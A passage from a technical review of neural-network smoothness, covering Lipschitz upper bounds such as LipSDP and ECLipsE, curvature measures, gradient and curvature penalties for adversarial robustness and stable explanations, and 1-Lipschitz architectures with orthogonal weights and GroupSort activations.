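Kuang and colleagues searched for the best such rescaling of a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The search lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a much more elaborate method, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement.

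It can't fix every case. In another of their examples, y = ReLU(1000x) feeds into z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of the layers' constants is a million. The product also leaves out biases, which determine whether neurons are steep at the same inputs or at different ones.

### Semidefinite programs

The product bound would still hold if the activations had slopes anywhere between −1 and 1. A ReLU's slope is never negative, and using this fact gives a tighter bound. Take ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). If the two slopes could have any sign, the difference could have a slope of 5. With both slopes between 0 and 1, it can't exceed 3. (The true constant is 1, because the two neurons switch on together.)

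LipSDP, a method from 2019, applies this to a whole network. If switching between any two network inputs changes a neuron's input by p and its output by q, a slope between 0 and 1 means that q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative number, adds the results, and searches for the multipliers that give the smallest value of L provable from the sum. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

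Syed and Hu describe the result as the tightest upper bound guaranteed to be computable in polynomial time, though it ignores biases. The original theorem allowed multipliers that link different neurons, but other researchers found counterexamples to that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using only one multiplier per neuron. It is worth checking whether older code does the same.

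LipSDP's matrix grows with every layer, so LipSDP is slow for deep networks. ECLipsE solves a sequence of small problems instead of one large one, so its running time grows linearly with depth. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while those of a faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, are looser. ECLipsE-Fast computes the multipliers with a formula, so it needs no solver. Syed and Hu show that this formula is one of many possible choices, and combine several to get tighter bounds with a similar amount of computation.

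### Bounds near one input

A certificate for one photograph only needs a bound on the slopes near that photograph. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) takes a ball around the input and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can receive. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout the ball, its slope is exactly 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is exactly 0. Narrower ranges of slopes give a tighter bound. Biases now affect the bound too, because they help set the input ranges.

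The local bound can be far tighter than the product bound. For one network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the local bound fell close to that slope and was still proven to hold across the whole ball. But this network had only five inputs and random weights, so a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons is a more realistic guide to the benefit. Its average certified radius was 6.14 times larger with the local bound than with the product bound.

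Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison also shows what sizes these methods can handle:

| Method | Result on fully connected networks |
|---|---|
| SeqLip, from Virmaux and Scaman | no answer within 10 minutes for 5 layers of 40 neurons |
| LipSDP, on the whole network | good bounds up to about 25 layers, but over an hour for 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 neurons |
| LipSDP, in blocks of 10 layers | handles the larger networks, but multiplies the blocks' bounds |
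| ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Gen-Local | handle the larger networks whole |

The largest of these networks has 70 layers of 120 neurons, or 8,400 in all. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks to future work, so for an ordinary image classifier the product is often the only upper bound that is practical to compute.

### Measuring curvature

Srinivas and colleagues define the normalised curvature of f at x as

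C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

where the numerator is the spectral norm of the Hessian and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio estimates how much the gradient changes, relative to its own length, per unit of distance.

The Hessian norm alone doesn't distinguish a straight function from a flat one. The second derivative of 0.001 sin(10x) is at most 0.1, and that of 100x + x²/2 is 1, so the sine counts as more linear by this measure. But the sine's slope changes sign every 0.31 units, while the other function's slope changes by 1% per unit near x = 0. Normalised curvature, which divides the Hessian norm by the gradient norm, is about 0.01 for the nearly straight function and typically around 10 for the sine.

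The same reversal occurs in real networks. In Srinivas and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, the network trained with a slope penalty had a lower Hessian norm than the one trained with a curvature penalty (777 against 1,144), even though its normalised curvature was higher. Its Hessian norm was low largely because its gradients were small.

Power iteration doesn't require storing the whole Hessian. It needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which backpropagation can compute with a few times as much computation as a gradient. This product would be zero for a ReLU network, so Srinivas and colleagues used a softplus with β = 1,000 as a stand-in for the ReLU. Comparing the gradients at two nearby inputs is another option, and it also detects the jumps in the gradient at a ReLU network's creases. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022)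 does this by slightly changing the colours of the first input, so that the second still looks like a real photograph.

### What ordinary networks look like

Training makes networks steeper. In Khromov and Singh's experiments on a small one-dimensional version of MNIST, the largest sampled slope grew 63-fold between the start and end of training for a network with 256 hidden neurons, and 40-fold for one with 65,536.

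For deep networks, the two bounds are very far apart. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product exceeded the largest sampled slope by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training. Sampling harder inputs changed the lower bound by less than a factor of two, so nearly all of the gap probably comes from the looseness of the upper bound.

A network's smoothness also depends on its width. As networks get wider, their error on new data often falls, rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit all its training examples, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Khromov and Singh found that the network's slopes follow this pattern too. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the largest slope, the average slope and the product bound all peaked near the same width as the test loss.

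Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same pattern in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. Their "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root-mean-square of the slopes at the training points, so it can be far below the maximum slope. The pattern is more convincing because it appears under different measures. A plausible explanation is that when a network has barely enough capacity, its function must bend sharply to pass through every training example, whereas a larger network can fit them more smoothly.

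Wrong labels make the learned function bend more sharply. The 2022 study found higher peaks in the sharpness of the loss around mislabelled images, but very large networks fitted even these images smoothly and confidently predicted the wrong label over a wide area. Some networks in the study also became smoother without becoming more accurate.

Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of CIFAR-10's labels and found that the network's largest slope rose while it could still memorise them, then fell. Once the labels are too random to learn, the best a network can do is give nearly the same answer for every input. A low Lipschitz constant may therefore mean only that the network has learned very little, so the constant should always be reported alongside the accuracy.

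### Which number to report

| Purpose | Number | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certify predictions | A proven upper bound on L | The whole space, or a ball around each test input |
| Show that a network is too steep | The largest slope found | Any inputs, including adversarial ones |
| Compare two networks | Largest and average slope | The same test inputs for both |
| Judge the stability of gradient maps | Normalised curvature | Test inputs |

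Smoothness is usually better measured on test inputs than on training inputs. Srinivas and colleagues found that the gradient and Hessian norms of the loss were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature hardly differed. This is probably because the loss is almost flat where the network already predicts the correct label with near certainty, as it does on most training images. The flatness shrinks the gradient and the Hessian together, so their ratio, the normalised curvature, changes little.

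Adding inputs to the sample can raise the largest measured slope but never lower it, so a comparison is fair only if each network is measured on the same number of inputs. A report should also state the norm, the pixel scale and which output's slope was measured.

A sampled slope can show when a better upper bound on L would not help, though it cannot certify a prediction. Any valid L for the region around an image is at least as large as the Jacobian's spectral norm at that image. If the margin formula gives too small a radius even with that norm in place of L, the network itself has to change.

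## Penalising slope and curvature during training

A network that is too steep or too sharply curved needs different training, and the most direct change is to add a term to the loss. The optimiser then minimises

L(x) + λP(x),

where L is the ordinary loss on a training example, P measures slope or curvature at that example, and λ sets how much P counts. The table lists the usual choices. In it, H is a Hessian, v is a random vector, z is a chosen direction and h is a small step.

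| Penalty | P(x) | Extra computation | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | ‖∇L(x)‖² | one backward pass to the input | slope of the loss |
| Jacobian | squared Frobenius norm of J(x) | one backward pass per class, or a single one with a random vector | slopes of all the scores |
| Hessian | ‖Hv‖², averaged over v | two backward passes | curvature in all directions |
| Finite difference | ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² | gradients at two inputs | curvature along z |
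| Local linearity | largest gap between L(x + δ) and L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ | a short search for the worst δ | bending within a neighbourhood |

The optimiser also has to differentiate the penalty with respect to the weights, which makes the usual backward pass longer.

### Penalising the slope

The loss-gradient penalty is Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation. An ordinary training step runs the network forward once and backward once. With the penalty, the program first computes ∇L with respect to the input, then backpropagates through that calculation to find how each weight affects ‖∇L‖².

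Reported slowdowns vary with the network and the software. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training, and Srinivas and colleagues measured 2.7 times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data). Mehrpanah and colleagues reported a factor of about four. They call their method explicit curvature regularisation, but it penalises the slope of the loss, because their formula squares the gradient of the correct class's log-probability, which is the loss with its sign changed.

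The Jacobian penalty is the sum of the squared lengths of all the scores' gradients. Computing it exactly for 1,000 classes takes 1,000 backward passes. A faster method multiplies each score by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, adds the results, and takes the gradient of the sum. This takes one backward pass, and the squared length of the resulting gradient equals the full penalty on average.

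For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the two penalties are related by

∇L = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss gradient can therefore be small because the scores have small slopes, or because the network is almost certain of the correct answer.

### Results on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the loss-gradient penalty on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset they trained the same small convolutional network in four ways: normally, with the penalty, with adversarial training, and with defensive distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the softened probabilities of an earlier one. They then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method and tested all four on each set of altered images,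 to compare direct attacks with transferred ones, which use images made to fool a different network.

The penalised networks held up best against transferred attacks with large changes. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for changes up to 0.3 per pixel, the size used in that training. On SVHN, a network trained with both methods was the most robust to direct attacks and to attacks transferred from ordinary networks.

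Direct attacks on the penalised networks still worked. The resulting images also fooled all the other networks, and people more often saw them as what the attacker wanted the network to see. An attacker who can't see a network's weights could train a penalised network and attack that instead. None of the defences in the study stopped such attacks, so the resistance to transferred images depends partly on the attacker using an ordinary network.

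On MNIST and notMNIST, images made by attacking the distilled networks fooled no network, including the distilled ones. The loss gradient had become so small that the computer rounded it to zero, an extreme case of gradient masking, so the attack left the images unchanged. Images made to fool other networks still fooled the distilled networks, and so did attacks aimed at a particular wrong class.

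### How confidence can satisfy the penalty

A single logistic unit shows how this happens. Its score is s = w·x, and it gives class 1 the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). If the correct label is 1, the loss gradient with respect to x is −(1 − σ(s))w. With a weight norm of 5 and a score of 5, the probability is 0.993 and the loss gradient has length 0.033. The squared length is only 0.001, although the score's slope is 5.

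The table shows what happens when training scales the weights up or down while the input stays the same.

| Weight norm (slope of the score) | Score | Squared loss gradient | Distance to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0011 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0000002 | 1 |

Raising the weight norm from 5 to 10 makes the penalty more than 5,000 times smaller, even though the score becomes twice as steep and an attacker needs the same change as before to flip the prediction. The ordinary loss also falls, so both terms push training toward larger weights.

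Inputs close to the boundary have the opposite effect. At a distance of 0.1, the same doubling raises the penalty from 3.6 to 7.2. The problem is therefore worst when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly and by a wide margin, as large networks often do.

Defensive distillation scales the scores in this way. It divides them by a temperature (50 in this study) during training and removes the division afterwards, which makes them 50 times larger. In 32-bit arithmetic, the unit's probability rounds to 1 once the score passes about 17, and the computed loss gradient is then exactly zero. An attack aimed at the wrong label doesn't have this problem because it uses the gradient of the loss for that label, which has length 4.97 for the unit with a score of 5.

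Penalising the gradient of the score avoids this problem, because the squared gradient is 25 however confident the unit is. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried computing the penalty as if every class were equally likely to be correct, which gives 6.1 for the same unit. This version was slightly less effective against the fast gradient sign method and sometimes destabilised training. Their penalised networks gave higher probabilities to the other classes than networks trained without the penalty did, so confidence probably doesn't explain the robustness they found.

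### Why adversarial training flattens the loss

For a small change δ, the loss at the altered input is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the middle term can add at most ε‖∇L‖₁, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst altered input its attack can find, so it pushes down all three terms even without an explicit slope or curvature penalty.

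Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) that adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature of the loss and made networks behave much more linearly. In Srinivas and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, adversarial training more than halved the average gradient length and cut normalised curvature to about a quarter.

The attack used in training usually takes several steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. This takes more computation, but it detects losses that start flat and then rise steeply. A one-step attack uses only the slope at the original image, so it can fail if the network learns a loss that curves just beyond that image.

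### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For years, gradient penalties looked much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the difference to the ReLU. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, to minimise

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/0.225) ‖∇L‖₁,

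with ε = 4/255. The factor 0.225 is there because the network receives pixel values divided by that number. Apart from the weights 0.8 and 1.2, this is the loss plus the first-order estimate of how much an attack of size ε could raise it.

The comparison used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the best adversarial training recipe of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A pass is one forward or backward run through the network.

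| Training | Passes per batch | Unaltered images | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 8 | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

Training with the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's accuracy at the largest attack size, using 63% of the computation and no altered images. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased accuracy under attack by another 0.9 points but reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

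In a controlled test on ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, the penalty worked much better with a smooth activation. With ReLUs, the penalised network's accuracy was only 16.94% on unaltered images and 6.82% under attack. With GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, it was 60.34% and 30.00%. For adversarial training, switching to GELUs raised accuracy under attack by only about one point, from 31.60% to 32.64%.

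The likely reason is that the optimiser needs the activation's second derivative to work out how the weights affect the gradient. A ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the calculation misses how the gradient would change if a crease moved. Training with the penalty also collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes, which may have misled earlier researchers as well.

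The penalty's main weakness is that it acts only at the training images. On unaltered test images, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same gradient length (0.31 for both) and normalised curvature (2.15 and 2.17). But the penalised network's slope and curvature rose faster in the direction of an attack than the adversarially trained network's, which probably accounts for much of the remaining 4.5-point gap. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues continued training the adversarially trained network with the penalty applied to altered images, its accuracy under attack reached 56.49%.

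They also tried to make the class score's gradient resemble the edges in the image, without limiting its length. This alone gave 35.02% accuracy under the largest attacks. An earlier version compared the edges with the absolute values of the gradient, which are what a saliency map shows. Training then produced gradients that met this requirement but whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and the network became no more robust. A saliency map can therefore look good even when the gradient has the roughness that the penalty should remove.

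### Checking for false robustness

The easiest way to detect gradient masking is to change the attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that, at one point in training, a network trained only on one-step attacks classified 52% of images correctly under a one-step attack but only 9.78% under a 100-step attack. Testing it only with the attack used in training would have overstated its accuracy under attack about fivefold.

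Their gradient-penalised network passed several checks that a masked network would probably fail:

- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the permitted change grew. If it had levelled off, the attack would have been missing inputs that must exist.
- Doubling the number of steps in most of the attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- Images transferred from the adversarially trained network left it 63.59% accurate, while a direct attack of the same kind left it about 54% accurate. With masked gradients, the transferred images could well have done more damage, as they did to the distilled networks.

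Attacks that use no gradients can also expose false robustness. Srinivas and colleagues tested their networks with Square, which changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Their network with penalties on both slope and curvature was 64.7% accurate under Square and 52.5% accurate under a strong gradient-based attack. If Square had reduced accuracy more than the gradient-based attack, the gradients would have been suspect. Passing these tests doesn't certify a radius within which no attack can succeed.

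### Penalising curvature

Computing the full Hessian H of one output takes a backward pass for every input feature, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the sum of its squared entries, using a random vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. They compute the single number v·∇g(x), where g is the score of the predicted class, and differentiate it again to get Hv. If H has 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ‖Hv‖² = 9v₁² + v₂², which averages 10, the sum of the squared entries. The same holds for any Hessian, because the cross terms average to zero. Each estimate takes two backward passes, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise.

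They combined this penalty with weight decay and a softplus with β = 10, and compared the result with a plain ReLU network on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 2.5%, the average correlation between the gradient maps of the original and noisy images rose from 0.32 to 0.73. For integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Accuracy held up with β at 5 or 10, but dropped slightly when β was below 5 and sharply when weight decay was very strong. The experiment used random noise, so it is weaker evidence about changes designed to alter the explanation.

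The finite-difference penalty compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short step away, in the direction z that an attack would take. Dividing the difference by the step length h gives approximately Hz. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who proposed the penalty, report that it is as robust as adversarial training and more efficient. Srinivas and colleagues found that both methods took about 500 seconds per epoch and that the penalty gave somewhat lower robustness (61.3% against 64.7% under attacks of length 0.1).

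A local-linearity penalty covers a whole neighbourhood. It searches for the δ that maximises

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ|,

which is the largest error of the straight-line approximation. If this error is at most g, then an attack can raise the loss by at most |∇L(x)·δ| + g. The slope needs a limit too, because a steep straight line has no approximation error.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports that networks trained this way are less prone to gradient masking, so the search for δ needs fewer steps. Training was five times faster than regular adversarial training. Rocamora and colleagues later proposed a measure that takes less computation and requires no input gradient. It picks two random points near the image and compares the loss at a point between them with the corresponding weighted average of the losses at those two points. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz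 and colleagues found average squared errors of 0.0036 for ordinary training, 0.000019 for the gradient penalty and 0.000008 for adversarial training.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues control curvature through the layers instead of measuring it at each training image. The idea is easiest to see in a chain of functions of one variable. The slope of the chain is the product of the layers' slopes, so its logarithm is a sum. Differentiating that sum gives

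f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) × (the product of the slopes of all layers before i).

The left-hand side is the normalised curvature, apart from its sign. It stays small if each layer has low curvature and the layers before it don't stretch their inputs much. The version for real networks has the same form, with spectral norms in place of slopes and extra factors for the layer widths.

Linear layers have no curvature, so all of it comes from the activations. For a softplus, the ratio fᵢ″/fᵢ′ is never more than β. But an ordinary softplus with a small β causes trouble in deep networks. It returns (ln 2)/β at zero, and applying it n times gives ln(n + 1)/β. With β = 0.1 and 18 layers, an input of zero becomes about 29. The centred softplus removes this offset:

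s₀(x) = (1/β) ln((1 + exp(βx))/2).

It always returns 0 for an input of 0. It approaches the straight line x/2 as β falls towards 0, and the ReLU as β grows. Each activation layer has its own β, which the optimiser adjusts during training.

Two other changes limit how much the layers can stretch their inputs. One divides each weight matrix or convolution by its spectral norm. The other limits the scaling in batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation and can therefore greatly amplify a channel that varies little. Forcing the largest scaling factor down to 1 often made training fail, so Srinivas and colleagues cap it at a number γ, learned separately for each layer.

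The penalty is then

λ₁ Σ βᵢ + λ₂ Σ ln γⱼ,

with one sum over the activation layers and the other over the batch normalisation layers. It depends only on these few numbers, so it needs no gradient with respect to the input. A direct penalty on the theoretical bound would contain the product of all the γs, which can grow exponentially with depth. The logarithms turn that product into a sum.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. All the networks were between 76.5% and 77.4% accurate on unaltered images.

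| Training | Seconds per epoch | Normalised curvature | Accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 271 | 16.1% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 100 | 70 | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 160 | 70 | 17.7% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 270 | 89 | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network with loss-gradient penalty | 350 | 25 | 42.7% |
| Finite-difference penalty | 500 | 116 | 39.0% |
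| Adversarial training | 500 | 64 | 45.0% |

The combined method came within 2.3 points of adversarial training, took 70% as long, and had by far the lowest curvature. The method in the second row may be a better choice for someone who only wants steadier gradient maps. A softplus with ordinary weight decay matched the curvature of the full low-curvature design with no extra computation.

Used alone, the centred softplus reduced normalised curvature to 57, and the capped batch normalisation reduced it to 66. Dividing by spectral norms, the part that takes the most computation, didn't reduce it at all when used alone (359). Srinivas and colleagues still warn against dropping parts in other architectures, because unrestricted layers can grow to compensate for the restricted ones.

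This penalty encourages low curvature everywhere but doesn't guarantee it. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives a proven limit that is easy to compute. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the bound on the network's curvature is the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Training can penalise this sum directly to enlarge the certified radii of predictions.

### Training explanations to be certifiably stable

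In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) penalise a proven limit on how much the gradient can change. They replace each input feature with an interval and work out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron can take. They then do the same for the backward pass, which gives lower and upper limits for each entry of the gradient.

A softplus neuron with a weight of 2 and an input between −0.1 and 0.1 has a score between −0.2 and 0.2. Its gradient lies between 0.24 and 1.76 when β = 10, and between 0.90 and 1.10 when β = 1. The penalty is the sum of the widths of these intervals over all the features, so lowering β from 10 to 1 reduces it here from 1.52 to 0.20. In larger networks the intervals are wider than the true ranges, but they still contain every gradient that an attacker could reach.

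Computing the limits takes about as much work as four forward passes. Wicker and colleagues tried the method on six datasets of financial records, handwritten digits and medical images, and it was the only method they tested that gave useful certificates on all six. On the financial datasets, they aimed to certify that no small change to a person's record could make protected attributes such as gender look falsely important in the explanation. They found no loss of accuracy on these datasets.

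Accuracy fell more on images. On MNIST, it dropped by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the interval around each pixel during training. The drop was about 5% on a set of skin images and 3% on chest X-rays. An ordinary network for the X-rays also resisted the attacks well, but its intervals were too wide to prove anything.

For one small MNIST network, the certificate showed that no possible image could move the explanation into a corner of the picture. This is less surprising given that a strong enough penalty can turn a network into a linear classifier, which has the same gradient everywhere. Wicker and colleagues show this effect of the penalty in a two-dimensional example.

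### When a model states its own weights

Some networks produce an explanation along with each prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks, from 2018, compute a list of concepts c(x) and a weight for each one, θ(x), and add up the weighted concepts to get the output:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) cᵢ(x).

This looks like a linear model, but the weights can change with the input. If they change quickly, they don't describe how the output responds. The training loss therefore includes the penalty

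‖∇f(x) − J_c(x)ᵀθ(x)‖,

where J_c is the Jacobian of the concepts. The second term is what the gradient would be if the weights stayed fixed, so the penalty measures how much of the true gradient comes from changes in the weights. It makes the stated weights agree with the model's local behaviour, which improves the explanation's fidelity.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler model for tables of data, in which the concepts are the input features. Suppose the true function is x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4) the correct answer is 14, which a network can reach with the true weights of 1 and 3, but also with weights of 7 and 0, which wrongly imply that x₂ has no effect. The model's original training loss also penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which can encourage such misleading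 answers. For example, weights of 0 and 3.5 also give 14 at this point, but they receive a smaller penalty than the true weights because they add up to 3.5 instead of 4.

The exact gradient penalty for the weights 7 and 0 is (7 − 1)² + (0 − 3)² = 45. Hammer and colleagues think this penalty takes too much computation and is too sensitive to tiny ripples in the function. Their local fidelity penalty instead compares the network's real output with the output predicted from the weights at x, using points between x and its neighbours in the data. At (2, 5), the real output is 17 but weights of 7 and 0 give 14, so the squared error is 9. At (3, 6), both outputs are 21, so the error is zero. The neighbours therefore need to lie in several directions from x. If two features always rise and fall together in the data, the penalty may leave false weights in place.

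In a test on synthetic data, two features had true effects of 0.667 and 0.905, but one network trained without the penalty gave them weights of −0.005 and 0.009. With the penalty, the weights were 0.656 and 0.913, and the prediction error barely changed. On seven real datasets, the penalty raised the average AUROC (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) from 0.808 to 0.818. Plain logistic regression, whose weights need no such correction, scored 0.820. The penalty clearly corrects the weights in this type of network, but these results give little reason to choose the network over a linear model for such data.

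### Smoother networks without a penalty

The learning rate can also make a network smoother. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½aw² in one weight w, where a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa, so w shrinks only if a is below 2/η. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this limit on the curvature from 200 to 20. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved minima.

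This concerns curvature in the weights, but the first layer links it to the inputs. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, then

W(x + δ) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

Changing the input x by δ affects the rest of the network exactly as changing the first layer's weights W by some ΔW would. If the loss curves gently in those weights, it should also curve gently in the input, as long as W is not too large compared with x. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this for training that has nearly converged, assuming that a related ratio, summed over all the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

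They tested the idea on ImageNette by searching for small input changes that altered the gradient map's direction as much as possible while keeping the output similar. Their score runs from about 0 for a map that keeps its direction to 2 for one that reverses. For a ResNet-50, a higher learning rate lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. The loss-gradient penalty gave a score of 0.11 and 84% accuracy, but required about four times as much computation. A vision transformer's score fell less, from 0.11 to 0.07.

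The scores varied a lot between images. The six-point gain in accuracy suggests that the original learning rate was a poor choice, so a well-tuned network may gain less. All the networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, and the effect on large pretrained models is untested. Still, trying a few higher learning rates takes much less effort than adding a penalty, so it makes sense to do that first.

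## Building the bound into the layers

A penalty makes a network smoother near its training images but leaves the Lipschitz constant of the whole network unknown. A network can have a known bound on this constant from the start if none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs. The layers' constants multiply, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz, and the certified radius of a prediction is its margin divided by √2.

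No part of the network may increase the distance between two inputs. A linear layer Wx + b meets this condition if the spectral norm of W is at most 1. The bias b doesn't matter, because it shifts both outputs equally. A ReLU also meets the condition. A skip connection doesn't, because x + f(x) can double a distance, but taking the average of x and f(x) instead does. Batch normalisation can amplify a channel, so *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, replaces it with a step that only subtracts each channel's mean.

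Fixing the limit at 1 loses nothing, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radii. But the network can be much flatter than the limit requires, which makes its margins and certified radii small.

### Two ways to bound one matrix

The weight matrix [[3, 0], [4, 5]] stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 6.71 and vectors along (1, −1) by 2.24. These factors are its singular values. Spectral normalisation divides the matrix by the larger singular value. Orthogonalisation sets both to 1 and otherwise changes the matrix as little as possible, which here gives a rotation by 27 degrees.

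| Version | Matrix | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | [[3, 0], [4, 5]] | 6.71 and 2.24 |
| Spectral normalisation | [[0.45, 0], [0.60, 0.75]] | 1 and 0.33 |
| Orthogonalisation | [[0.89, −0.45], [0.45, 0.89]] | 1 and 1 |

Both new matrices are 1-Lipschitz, but they behave differently in a deep network. Suppose ten spectrally normalised layers each shrink the same direction to a third of its length. Together they shrink it to about 0.00002 of its original length. A feature in that direction then has almost no effect on the scores, however useful it is for telling the classes apart.

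Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same matrices, so the gradient shrinks too, and the early layers learn very slowly. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call this gradient norm attenuation in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*. Ten orthogonal layers don't shrink the gradient. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has to discard some directions, but the gradient still passes back through it at full length if the rows of its matrix are perpendicular and have length 1.

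Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that requiring orthogonal weight matrices doesn't limit the functions a network can represent in the most important case, where a network with bounded weights has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. Each weight matrix in such a network can be replaced with one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function.

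### Activations that keep the gradient's length

Orthogonal weights alone don't preserve the gradient's length if the activations shrink it. A ReLU passes no gradient through a neuron with a negative input. If half the neurons in each layer have negative inputs and the gradient is spread evenly across the layer, its length falls by a factor of √2 per layer, or 32 over ten layers.

Anil and colleagues show that this is unavoidable with ReLUs in a plain stack of layers. If the weights have spectral norms of at most 1 and the activation functions act on one number at a time and never decrease, then a network with a slope of 1 almost everywhere must be linear. In their experiments, such ReLU networks kept most of their neurons active, which preserved the gradient but left the networks little ability to represent nonlinear functions.

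GroupSort, an alternative to ReLU, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. MaxMin turns (3, −4) into (−4, 3), which has the same length of 5, while ReLU returns (3, 0), which has a length of 3. Sorting only reorders the values, so the gradient keeps its length during backpropagation. Taking absolute values, which gives (3, 4), also preserves length because it only changes signs.

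The function |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. A first layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2). MaxMin sorts this into (−|x|/√2, |x|/√2), and a last layer with weights −1/√2 and 1/√2 returns exactly |x|. If ReLU replaces MaxMin, one of the two values becomes 0, and the largest multiple of |x| that a last layer of norm 1 can return is |x|/2. The ReLU network's margins and certified radii would therefore be half as large.

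### Pulling the weights towards orthogonality

The constraint can enter through the loss, the layers or the optimiser. Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks, from 2017, use the loss. They add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix, where the norm is the Frobenius norm, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero only if the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Unlike the penalties on slope and curvature, it depends only on the weights and needs no extra backward pass to the input.

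Brau and colleagues point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both at ½, is exactly one round of an older algorithm, Björck orthogonalisation:

W ← W(3I − WᵀW)/2.

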